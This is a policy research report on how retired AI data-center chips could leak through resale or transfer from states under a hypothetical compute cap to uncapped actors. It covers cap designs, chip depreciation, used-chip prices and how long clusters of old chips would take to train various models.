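# Leakage of retired AI chips to uncapped actors through resale and transfer

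## What would it mean for retired AI chips to leak out of a compute cap?

A compute cap is an agreed ceiling on AI computing power. States that sign one are capped states, and any state, firm or group outside the agreement is an uncapped actor. Leakage is the movement of AI chips from capped states to uncapped actors, by sale, gift or theft. Retired chips, which their owners have taken out of service whether or not they still work, are the obvious candidates. An operator that has replaced its old hardware has little reason to keep it and, under a cap, might be required to get rid of it. No compute cap is in force, so the limited evidence available comes from export controls on chips and from arms treaties, and it applies to a cap only by analogy.

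The worry comes from the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty), which capped the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons of NATO and Warsaw Pact states. Under the treaty, richer NATO members gave surplus weapons to poorer ones instead of destroying them, a practice known as "cascading". Those recipients were parties to the treaty with room under their own caps, whereas the fear about chips is that the surplus would go to buyers with no cap.

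### AI chips and how to count them

An AI chip is a data-center processor for training or running AI models. It does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once, and developers connect thousands of these chips to train a large model. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, so a regulator could count new chips at its factories, but that count would miss later resales.

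Five Nvidia chips matter here. Nvidia launched the V100 in May 2017 (Feldman 2017, *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU*). Epoch AI's *Methodology* dates the first shipments of the A100 to June 2020, the H100 to late 2022, the B200 to late 2024 and the B300 to mid-2025. The H200, released in 2024, is an H100 with more memory, and Epoch AI counts the two together.

| Chip | Launch | H100-equivalents per chip | Maximum power draw (watts) | Epoch AI's price estimate |
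|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | no figure | 300 | no figure |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.32 | 400 | $12,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 700 | $25,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.5 | 1,200 | $37,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 1,400 | $43,000 |

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit for adding up chips of different strengths. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second, divided by the H100's, times the number of chips. "8-bit" is a low-precision number format that AI companies now use widely for both training and running models. "Dense" means the figure excludes the speedup from skipping over zeros, which chipmakers can use to advertise higher speeds. Epoch AI's sales table of January 2026 lists 147,645 A100s for the first quarter of 2022 as 46,554 H100e, or about 0.32 each, and 520,940 B200s for the first quarter of 2025 as 1,316,170 H100e, or about 2.5 each.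 One B200 thus counts as about eight A100s. Epoch AI's Nvidia sales data begin in 2022, too late to give a value for the V100.

The same table's figures add up to about 900,000 A100s sold by Nvidia in 2022 and 2023, equivalent to some 282,000 H100e. Nvidia's B300 shipments in the third quarter of 2025 alone had almost five times as much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that about 4.3 million H100s and H200s had shipped by October 2025, with roughly fifteen times the computing power of those A100s. For a cap agreed in the next few years, the main concern is probably the retirement of the H100 generation.

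H100e rates chips by their specifications on paper, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. The B200 and B300 score the same although the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory, and an H200 with 141 gigabytes counts the same as an H100 with 80. Memory and the links between chips matter a good deal for running models, as distinct from training them. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* collection estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. If that is right, H100e probably overstates older chips' capacity for running agents.

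### Three forms a cap could take

The simplest cap would limit the number of chips a state may hold, but it would be easy to get around because an A100 and a B200 would each count as one chip. A state at its limit could replace every A100 with a B200 and multiply the computing power of that part of its stock by eight without breaking the rules. Each swap would leave the state with one surplus A100 to sell or transfer.

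Negotiators could instead set a ceiling on total performance, measured in H100e or a similar unit. The nearest precedent is a US export quota, which no importing country had agreed to. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three groups, with most US trading partners in the middle one. According to Mondaq's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired But AI Remains In Geopolitical Crosshairs*, each country in that group could have ordered up to 50,000 H100e until 2027 before a stricter licensing requirement applied. Orders of up to 1,700 H100e per buyer would not have counted toward the national total. The Trump administration revoked the framework in May 2025, a week before enforcement was expected to begin, so the quota was never tested.

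A ceiling on total computing power would push old chips out faster than a ceiling on the number of chips. A state that is already at its limit and buys one B200 has to give up about eight working A100s to make room. Its operators might be happy to do so, because they would keep the same computing power and use less electricity. Eight A100s draw up to 3,200 watts, while one B200 draws 1,200.

The remaining option is to limit the size of a training run, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Such a limit restricts how owners use their chips but not how many they own, so on its own it forces nobody to give up hardware.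 It could still make a large cluster less valuable to an owner who may no longer use it for large runs, and that owner might then want to sell. The draft would also restrict possession by prohibiting any concentration of chips above 16 H100e (about 50 A100s, or six B200s) outside monitored facilities.

Several governments already attach legal duties to models whose training exceeds a certain amount of computing. These thresholds are not caps, because a developer may continue training after crossing one.

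A cap does not look close either. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. In September 2026, an opinion column in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, described the obstacle as a collective action problem among companies and among countries, in which none can hold back because of the others. The column appeared just after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for international cooperation at the United Nations and President Trump rejected it there.

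The talks since then have been less ambitious. Before Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the two governments planned to discuss how to warn each other about AI safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. These accounts mention no limit on computing power.

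### Who is outside, and who does the selling

The evidence comes largely from export controls, but the countries those controls target only partly overlap with the outsiders that would matter under a compute cap. A restricted destination is a country to which AI chips cannot be sold under current export rules, or can be sold only with a license. The core of the US list is Country Group D:5, which comprises China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries under US embargoes. The US list may soon grow. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a planned rule with separate license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are at higher risk of diversion (reaching a user or place that the export authorization did not allow).

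Suppose the United States and China agreed on a cap that no other country joined. China would then be a capped state, and it would also remain a restricted destination unless the United States dropped its export rules. Smuggling used H100s into China would break US law, but the chips would have moved from one capped state to another, so the problem would be an undeclared holding inside the cap rather than leakage. A Western European ally that stayed out of the agreement would be uncapped, even though US export rules restrict sales to it very little. If an American cloud company sold the same H100s to a firm there, the sale might be legal, but it would be leakage. North Korea would be both uncapped and restricted.

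Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of US export controls through 2025. This is decent evidence that determined buyers can get chips the law denies them. It is much weaker evidence about sellers who hold more chips than a treaty lets them keep and are free to sell them, because no such sellers exist yet.

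Leakage covers only chips that move, so it excludes renting. A Chinese company that pays for time on chips in a Malaysian data center gains computing power, but the chips stay where they are. The planned US rule is aimed largely at such rentals.

It also matters who owns the chips. Governments owned the weapons that NATO members passed on under the CFE Treaty and decided on each transfer. A treaty can address such decisions directly because the governments that sign it are the ones making them. AI chips mostly belong to companies, which sell when offered a good enough price and may not know or care who gets the hardware after their buyer resells it. To control private resale, a capped state would have to regulate its own firms and then find out what those firms' customers did with the chips.

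The recorded cases so far involve private parties. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions to China ranges from a college student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting servers that Epoch AI estimates held about 80,000 chips. One case in between involved 400 A100s, or just 126 H100e. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. There are no comparable cases of governments passing on surplus chips, because no government has yet had to meet a compute cap. A transfer could also involve both governments and private parties, for example if a government brokered its companies' sales to an ally. Mondaq reports that the Trump administration has shown interest in government-to-government AI deals, though those concern access to American chips generally, not the disposal of old ones.

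### Surplus, destination and effect

A cap does not necessarily create surplus chips. If negotiators set the ceiling well above what states already hold, no state has to give up chips for some years. If they set it below current holdings, each state must cut the excess, which arms controllers call its reduction liability. Replacing old chips with new ones, as in the eight-for-one swap, adds to the surplus only if the old chips would otherwise have stayed in use. Owners without a cap retire chips too, so the surplus due to a cap is the number of chips retired under it minus the number that would have been retired anyway. Counting every retired chip overstates that surplus.

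Owners of surplus chips could scrap them, sell them to a capped state that still has room, or sell them to an uncapped actor. The outcome depends on price, export law and any treaty rules on disposal. Existing cooperation covers part of this problem. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration that, VOA reports, commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. That commitment would not cover a lawful sale of used chips to a country outside the cap.

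Whether leaked chips would change what outsiders can do depends partly on how much computing power outsiders already have. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. A cap on those two countries would therefore cover about 82% of the world's stock and leave about 18% outside. If a tenth of the capped stock leaked, the outsiders' holdings would grow by nearly half. That is a large increase, but it would be spread over many countries and firms, and a big training run needs thousands of chips in one place.

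The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024, so a batch of old chips that looks large today soon becomes a small share of total computing power. A cap that held down sales of new chips would slow that dilution, and the same retired H100s would remain a larger share for longer.

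## When do data-center chips leave service, and who buys them?

Owners retire AI chips when the chips break, when repairs cost too much, or when another chip would earn more from the same power and rack space. The last reason matters most for leakage because those chips still work and their owners can sell them.

Failures alone would take a long time to empty a data center. The best public figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 405B language model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, Meta counted 148 failures of GPUs (graphics processing units, the family of processors that includes Nvidia's AI chips), according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. Philpot estimates an annual failure rate of roughly 9%, but the numbers he quotes give about 6%. If 6% of the chips failed every year and nobody repaired any, a little over two thirds would still be running after six years. The true share could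 be higher, because a failure that interrupts training does not always ruin the chip. It could also be lower if chips fail more often as they age, which 54 days of data cannot show.

The end of a warranty gives owners another reason to retire hardware, though probably a weak one. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026), a survey of the second-hand market, found no published warranty period for Nvidia's data-center chips and no expected service life in the A100's datasheet. Once the warranty ends, the owner pays for replacements and might scrap an unreliable server. But scrapping a whole fleet for that reason would make little sense if 94 of every 100 chips last the year without failing.

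### Accounting lives and actual ages

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it (depreciation), so their accounts contain a rough forecast of when it will leave service. IntuitionLabs quotes the first four entries below from annual filings. The other three, from Philpot, are for "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

| Owner | Accounting life of servers | Latest change |
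|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6 years | up from 4 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | up from 4, in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | lengthened in 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some equipment | down from 6, in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | no figure |
| Lambda | 5 years | no figure |
| Nebius | 4 years | no figure |

The four large companies' figures cover servers and networking equipment in general, so they are not forecasts for AI chips. Companies also have a reason to choose long lives, because these raise reported profits. Meta's switch to a longer life cut its 2025 depreciation expense by $2.92 billion. Amazon shortened its estimate from the same date, citing the pace of AI development, only a year after it had lengthened the life of its servers from five years to six.

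The investor Michael Burry thinks the economic life of these chips is two to three years. He estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and he has bought options that pay out if Nvidia's share price falls.

Past retirements suggest that chips stay in service much longer. Philpot reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud service withdrew its machines with K80, P100 and P40 chips in August and September 2023, seven to nine years after Nvidia launched them. Azure withdrew its V100 machines in September 2025, more than eight years after that chip's launch. Individual chips may have been younger, since Microsoft could have bought them well after launch. Nvidia now aims to release a new generation every year, which might push old chips out sooner.

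If H100s and H200s last six years, the 4.3 million that shipped by October 2025 will leave service between late 2028 and late 2031. If they last as long as Azure's older chips did, most will leave in the early 2030s.

### Would the electricity bill retire an A100?

At 2026 prices it would not. The calculation below combines each chip's maximum power draw with the hourly rates that IntuitionLabs recorded in early September 2026 for RunPod, a company that rents out chips on demand. It assumes electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and doubles the chip's own consumption to allow for cooling and the rest of the server.

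| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $1.59 | $3.29 |
| Maximum power draw of the chip | 400 watts | 700 watts |
| Electricity per hour, chip only | $0.04 | $0.07 |
| Electricity per hour, with server and cooling | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Electricity as a share of rent | 5% | 4% |
| Hourly rent per kilowatt of chip power | $3.98 | $4.70 |

Electricity would cost as much as the A100's rent only if power rose to about $2 per kilowatt-hour or the rent fell to 8 cents an hour. Owners also pay for buildings, staff and networks, and they cannot rent out every chip every hour, but the margin is still wide.

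The short seller Jim Chanos, who questions the economics of CoreWeave's growth, puts the company's annual revenue at $9.2 million per megawatt of active power, and falling, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). That is about $1.05 for each kilowatt-hour the company could draw, so the result is again similar: electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would take roughly a tenth of revenue.

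An A100 is more likely to leave service because its owner has no spare power and wants to use the A100's share for a better chip. A data center with one megawatt available for chips could run 2,500 A100s or about 1,430 H100s. At RunPod's rates, the H100s would bring in $6.4 million more a year, but at Epoch AI's estimated price of $25,000 each, they would cost about $36 million. The swap would take more than five years to pay for itself, so few owners would make it.

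Replacing the A100s with B200s looks better. A B200 earns more per kilowatt than an A100 if it rents for more than $4.77 an hour. It would rent for about $8.20 if customers paid the same per H100-equivalent as they pay for an H100. At that rent, the 833 B200s that fit in the megawatt would earn about $25 million a year more than the A100s. They would cost about $31 million, so the extra revenue would cover the price of the chips in roughly 15 months, though the owner would also need new servers and probably new cooling. The $8.20 is hypothetical, and a lower rent would lengthen the payback.

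Power does seem scarce. Barkr, a company that values collateral for lenders, reports in *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) that about half of the data centers planned for 2026 are behind schedule because of limited grid capacity or shortages of things other than chips. It also cites waits of five to seven years for a grid connection in the most congested areas. Scarce power gives owners a reason to replace old chips, but it also limits where they can install new ones. Philpot notes that Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, needs full liquid cooling. An owner with an older air-cooled building might keep its A100s because the replacements would not fit without a rebuild.

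The result changes if the owner's main constraint is a compute cap measured in H100e. An A100 counts as 0.32 H100e, so at RunPod's rates it earns about $5 an hour per H100e, compared with $3.29 for an H100. Eight A100s rent for $12.72 an hour together. One B200 counts the same toward the cap and would have to rent for about $12.30 an hour to match them, even after accounting for its lower electricity use. Replacing eight A100s with one B200 could therefore be profitable for an owner short of power but lose money for an owner with power to spare. A cap on total performance might lead owners to retire fewer old chips than the chips' inefficiency would suggest.

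### Will buyers absorb the supply?

Nvidia usually answers people like Burry by saying that old chips move on to less demanding work. They first train the most advanced models, then run finished models for users ("inference"), and finally do general scientific computing. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, disputes this in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He accepts that old chips will find buyers but argues that they will sell for too little to justify accounting lives of five or six years.

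Kshirsagar argues that the businesses that buy older chips have grown much more slowly than Nvidia's data-center revenue, which had passed $115 billion a year when he wrote. Most companies rent AI services from large clouds and do not run their own chips. Each new generation also lowers what buyers will pay for the previous one. Kshirsagar compares this to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year. Nvidia has not cut its prices, but if a new chip does more work per dollar, it has a similar effect on the value of old chips, and a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months.

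Kshirsagar cites rental prices as evidence. According to the price-data company Silicon Data, H100s rented for $2.10 an hour on December 17, 2025, down from a peak of over $8, and A100s rented for $1.35. He interprets these prices as operating cost plus a small margin, with almost nothing charged for the hardware. He also expects H100s to become uneconomical to run where power is scarce, because newer Blackwell chips (the generation of the B200 and B300) are, by his account, roughly 25 times more efficient.

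The efficiency figure is too high for general use. Philpot gives it as an upper limit for particular inference tasks. On paper, a B200 performs about 1.5 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as an H100, and about 2.6 times as many as an A100. Barkr cites Nvidia's results on a standard industry benchmark, in which a B200 fine-tuned a language model about 2.2 times as fast as an H100 while drawing 1.7 times the power.

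Rents then rose in 2026. A post on the investment platform moomoo, a weak source, gives Silicon Data's indexes for February 24 as $1.40 for the A100 and $2.43 for the H100. These are 4% and 16% above Silicon Data's December figures. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that rents had risen 20% for H100s and 15% for A100s since the start of the year (Duprey 2026, *What Nvidia's CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand*). Nvidia's figure for the median price of a GPU-hour rose from about $2.00 in October 2025 to $2.70 in June 2026, according to the Czech site Volný (2026). Part of that rise could come from customers switching to newer chips.

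CoreWeave reported in its *CRWV Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that its average prices for A100s, H100s and H200s had all risen from the previous quarter. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), it reported a new A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after that chip first shipped, and a price increase of about 25% across its products in July. International Business Times reports another 10% increase later that quarter.

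These statements come from companies that have a lot to gain from high valuations of old chips. Nvidia sells the chips, owns close to 13% of CoreWeave according to Fortune (2026), and wants customers to believe their purchases will last. CoreWeave borrows against its hardware. On the August call, its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said prices for older chips were at or above where they were "years ago", while its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, compared them with prices about a year earlier. Agrawal added that only a "very limited part" of the fleet was coming up for renewal, so the A100 contract may be a favorable example from a small sample. CoreWeave did not disclose the contract's price or size.

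Still, data from SemiAnalysis and Silicon Data show rents moving in the same direction, and Kshirsagar himself proposed that healthy demand for old chips would show up in rents. By that test, his prediction has failed so far. His reading of the December rents also looks doubtful. At $1.35 an hour, an A100 earned about 17 times the electricity cost in the example above, and his article doesn't itemize other operating costs large enough to absorb the rest.

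Kshirsagar's argument about supply is harder to dismiss, because the largest batches of chips have not reached the resale market yet. Nvidia sold only about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, far fewer than the H100s that will follow. It reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of fiscal 2027 alone, nearly as much as the annual figure that worried Kshirsagar. Philpot, who is optimistic about the resale trade, expects chips bought today to reach that market between 2028 and 2030 and concedes that they could exceed demand. Rents in 2026 reflected a shortage of computing power that year, so they are weak evidence about prices when several million H100s come up for sale.

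Debt could bring some chips to market sooner. Yields on some CoreWeave bonds recently passed 16% because investors wanted a high return for the risk of lending to it (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). CoreWeave has said that customers' prepayments and hardware partners will cover most of its capital needs in 2027, but a weaker rental company that could not refinance might have to sell working chips quickly, whatever their remaining life.

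### From the first owner to the next

When a large cloud company replaces a row of A100 servers, it usually sells them in bulk to an IT asset disposition firm, which clears out old equipment, or directly to a reseller. Philpot names Procurri and Bitpro as examples of the former. Disposition firms test the hardware, wipe any stored data and look for a buyer, sometimes through a broker or an online marketplace. A refurbisher may then buy the servers, replace worn parts and offer a warranty. This can be profitable, since refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than untested ones, according to Philpot. However, memory and storage have become expensive, so buying a used server that needs a lot of both may no longer save much money.

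The refurbisher Alta Technologies offers a 90-day warranty on most listings and a three-year warranty under a separate program, but IntuitionLabs found that the three-year warranty does not transfer to later owners. A buyer who resells a chip therefore has no warranty-related reason to tell the refurbisher where it went. After two or three sales, the original cloud company may not know who has its old hardware.

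According to Philpot, the main buyers are neoclouds. A used server with eight H100s costs them about $150,000 to $180,000, while a new B300 server costs around $500,000. Other buyers include smaller businesses, research institutions, and companies in regions where new chips are hard to get. The last group is the most relevant to leakage, but Philpot does not name the regions or estimate how much these companies buy.

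It is also unclear how much large owners resell and how much they shred. Philpot describes the big cloud companies as the main source of supply but gives no volumes and does not discuss shredding. Amazon disclosed in its annual filing for 2024 that it had decided, mainly in the fourth quarter, to retire some servers and networking equipment early. IntuitionLabs points out that the filing does not show whether these included GPUs or whether any reached the resale market. Owners usually shred hardware to protect the data on it, which is mainly a concern for storage drives because an AI chip's memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Owners probably have little reason to shred working chips while buyers are offering thousands of dollars for them, but no public count confirms this.

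### Used prices and who quotes them

Nobody publishes a reliable record of completed sales. IntuitionLabs could not retrieve eBay's sales history, so it collected asking prices and remarks from forums, and price ranges from used-chip dealers. It warns against drawing conclusions about the whole market from these figures and remarks.

| Chip | Forum posts | Compute Exchange's range | Other quotes |
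|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 32 GB | $530 to $1,200 | no figure | no figure |
| A100, 40 GB | $2,000 to $4,500 | no figure | $7,800 refurbished |
| A100, 80 GB | no figure | $7,000 to $9,500 | up to $18,900 |
| H100, 80 GB | $18,000 (unused) | $16,000 to $27,000 | $25,000 to $30,000 |

The V100 figures include bulk offers from Chinese suppliers. The highest A100 price is a commercial listing that Philpot found in early 2026, and the highest H100 range comes from Barkr.

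Some of the spread comes from differences between the products. Nvidia sells the A100 both as a card that fits an ordinary server slot and as a module, the SXM version, that needs a special board. One Reddit commenter said a loose 40 GB module can cost as little as $2,500 because most people have no way to use it. In Barkr's early transaction data, whole servers with eight chips sold about four times as fast as single cards.

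The quotes also reflect the interests of the people giving them. Barkr, which sells valuations to lenders who accept chips as collateral, values A100s at $10,000 to $15,000, several times the forum prices. Its resale index reached a record in March 2026, 18% above July 2024, although hourly H100 rents had fallen 60% to 70% from their 2024 peak. Barkr concludes that resale prices are steadier than rents. This may be right, but the index draws partly on public listings, and sellers can leave an asking price unchanged for months after buyers stop paying it.

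Compute Exchange, which already arranged rentals of AI chips, opened a marketplace for used and refurbished ones on July 17, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Buyers submit a request, and the company matches them with a supplier and helps with shipping and payment. It has received requests for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. If those requests are serious, a single order could fill a data center, but the company has not reported how many ended in a sale. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, also founded Silicon Data, which publishes benchmarks for valuing used chips and is the source of Kshirsagar's rental prices.

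The largest public offer appeared on eBay in October 2026, when a reseller called Core 4 Solutions listed 300 racks from a decommissioned supercomputer for $59.7 million or the best offer. The racks held 9,600 A100s and 4,200 ordinary processors, so the asking price was about $6,200 per A100 with the servers included. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* valued the A100s alone at roughly $24 million, or $2,500 each, and the main components together at $28.1 million, less than half the asking price. The listing has since ended, and Mint found no confirmation of a sale, so the asking price is poor evidence of what the chips are worth. The listing is still good evidence that a reseller can offer thousands of working chips on a public website.

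A used A100 at $8,000 costs about as much as seven months of rent at RunPod's rate, so an owner with customers and electricity would normally do better to keep it. Prices are probably this low because many of the chips for sale no longer have a place in a working data center. Barkr and Kshirsagar disagree about most of this market, but both stress that a chip is worth much less without power, cooling and a network. The need for this infrastructure also limits who could use leaked chips. The 9,600 A100s on eBay would draw 3.8 megawatts by themselves, or about 7.7 megawatts with the allowance for servers and cooling used above, so a buyer of them all would need a site that could supply that much power.

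## What can a cluster of retired chips still do?

With a good network and enough electricity, the 9,600 A100s that a reseller listed on eBay could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, in about 39 days. The largest known training run would take them about 13 years.

Whether that matters depends on what a cap is for. A cap might be meant to stop outsiders from rivaling the most advanced developers, which depends on relative capability, or how an outsider's models compare with the best models anywhere. It might also be meant to keep a dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, out of more hands. In that case absolute capability matters, meaning what the outsider's models can do regardless of what anyone else has. The same old chips can provide more absolute capability every year even as they fall further behind the frontier.

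### Four generations compared

The specifications below come from Nvidia (2019) for the V100, Nvidia (2026) for the B200, and Nvidia's product pages for the A100 and H100. They are for the module version of each chip. Speeds are for dense computation, so the table gives half of Nvidia's headline figures for the H100 and B200, which are for sparse computation.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
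| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | no figure | 624, whole numbers only | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 16 or 32 | 40 or 80 | 80 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 0.9 | 1.6 or 2.0 | 3.35 | 7.7 |
| Links to other chips in the server (gigabytes per second) | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Maximum power draw (watts) | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
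| Watts per H100e, at 16-bit speed | 2,370 | 1,270 | 700 | 440 |

This report counts a B200 as about 2.3 H100e, a little below Epoch AI's figure of 2.5. Nvidia rates the chip higher in its GB200 systems, where it can draw 1,200 watts.

Older chips therefore need larger clusters and more power for the same work. The 9,600 A100s amount to about 3,000 H100e and draw 3.8 megawatts, counting only the chips. Matching their nominal performance would take about 24,000 V100s drawing 7.2 megawatts, or 1,330 B200s drawing 1.3 megawatts.

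The H100e figures understate the gap in one respect, because newer chips can train in number formats that older ones lack. ALCF (2021), the supercomputing facility at Argonne National Laboratory, lists only one 16-bit format, FP16, for the V100's matrix-multiplying units. The A100 added BF16, which covers a much wider range of magnitudes and so makes numerical failures less likely in a large training run. The A100's 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, which often suffice for running a model but are awkward for training one. The H100 introduced an 8-bit floating-point format. A developer who can train in that format gets 1,979 trillion operations per second from an H100 but only 312 trillion from an A100, which raises the H100's advantage from about three to one to about six to one. Nvidia itself projects a smaller advantage, up to four to one, for training GPT-3, a large model from 2020.

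### The training-time calculation

The time a run takes is its size in FLOP divided by the speed of the cluster. For the 9,600 A100s, that speed is

9,600 × 312 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second.

The 0.4 is utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that a real training run achieves. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for each other. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a cluster the size of Meta's, with 16,384 H100s.

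| Training run | Size in FLOP | 9,600 A100s | 16,384 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10 days | 2 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 39 days | 7 days |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 48 days | 9 days |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 190 days | 36 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 year | 68 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 13 years | 2.4 years |

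Scher and colleagues give the sizes for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The GPT-4 figure rounds down Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is based on the hardware and the length of the run and is labeled low-precision. Epoch AI rates its Llama figure as more reliable and lists Grok 4 as the largest known run.

The assumption about the network is the most likely to fail. In training, each chip works on a share of the model or the data, and the chips exchange results after every step, so one slow connection can hold up thousands of them. The links in the first table join only the chips inside a server. A buyer also needs fast switches and cables between servers, which someone who bought loose chips might not have. Nvidia says its InfiniBand equipment can connect thousands of A100s and reports that 2,048 of them trained BERT, a small language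 model, in under a minute. That is decent evidence about the hardware but weak evidence about a run lasting months. If a poor network cut utilization to 20%, all the times in the table would double.

Breakdowns would also slow the work. At the failure rate Meta recorded on its H100s, a cluster of 9,600 chips would have about 1.6 failures a day, or roughly 310 over 190 days. Training software can save its progress and restart, so the operator would lose some time and need spare chips. Older chips may well fail more often. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* mentions declining reliability in refurbished boards but gives no rate.

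The chips are inefficient, but powering them for the 190-day run would cost much less than buying them. The run would use about 36 gigawatt-hours, including servers and cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $3.6 million, or about 6% of the reseller's asking price for the hardware.

The calculation also leaves out staff, training data and the experiments that developers do before a final training run. Still, a wait of 39 or even 190 days is not long for someone who wants a fixed capability, though it would severely harm a company trying to keep up with the frontier.

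### Running a finished model

Running a model takes much less coordination between chips than training one. The operator loads a copy of the model onto each chip or small group of chips, and each copy can answer requests without exchanging data with the rest of the cluster. When a chip breaks, the operator temporarily loses one copy while the others keep running.

Running a model mainly requires enough memory to hold it. gpt-oss-120B has roughly 120 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At 16 bits each, they take up 240 gigabytes, which would fill three 80-gigabyte A100s. Compressed to 4 bits each, they take up 60 gigabytes and fit on one. If the 9,600 A100s had 80 gigabytes each, they could hold 9,600 compressed copies.

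Speed often depends on memory too. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, limits most of this work. A model with 27 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 27 gigabytes. A V100 could read all of it about 33 times a second, an A100 75 times, an H100 124 times and a B200 285 times. These are upper limits on tokens per second for a single user. By this measure the B200 is less than nine times as fast as the V100, compared with 18 times in 16-bit arithmetic, and 33 tokens a second is faster than most people read.

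Hobbyists are already running language models on V100s. *9-летняя видеокарта Nvidia Tesla V100 переживает вторую молодость*, an October 2026 article on the Russian hardware site iXBT, describes one who paired a V100 with a gaming card and ran models of 27 billion parameters. The article puts the cost of such a V100 system at about $2,000 and reports that demand has raised the chip's price by about $200. On a larger scale, Tom's Hardware relays a report that Chinese firms were rebuilding used A100s and H100s into systems for running models.

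Nvidia's marketing seems to contradict the idea that old chips fall less far behind new ones in running models than in training them. The company projects that a B200 will train a very large model three times as fast as an H100 but run it up to 15 times as fast. The second figure assumes a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, prompts of about 32,000 tokens and a new token every 50 milliseconds, which favors the newer chip. The gap is smaller with gpt-oss-120B. In SemiAnalysis tests from April 2026 cited by Nvidia, a million tokens cost about 9 cents on an H100 and 2 cents on a B200. Even that comparison used different software on the two chips, and Nvidia says that software improvements alone had cut the newer chips' cost per token to a fifth of its level at launch.

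An owner of old chips would pay more per answer and would struggle to serve the largest models quickly. That would hurt a company competing for customers, but it might not matter to someone who wants a particular capability. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are free to download, so an outsider who wants only what they can do doesn't need a training cluster.

### Better algorithms

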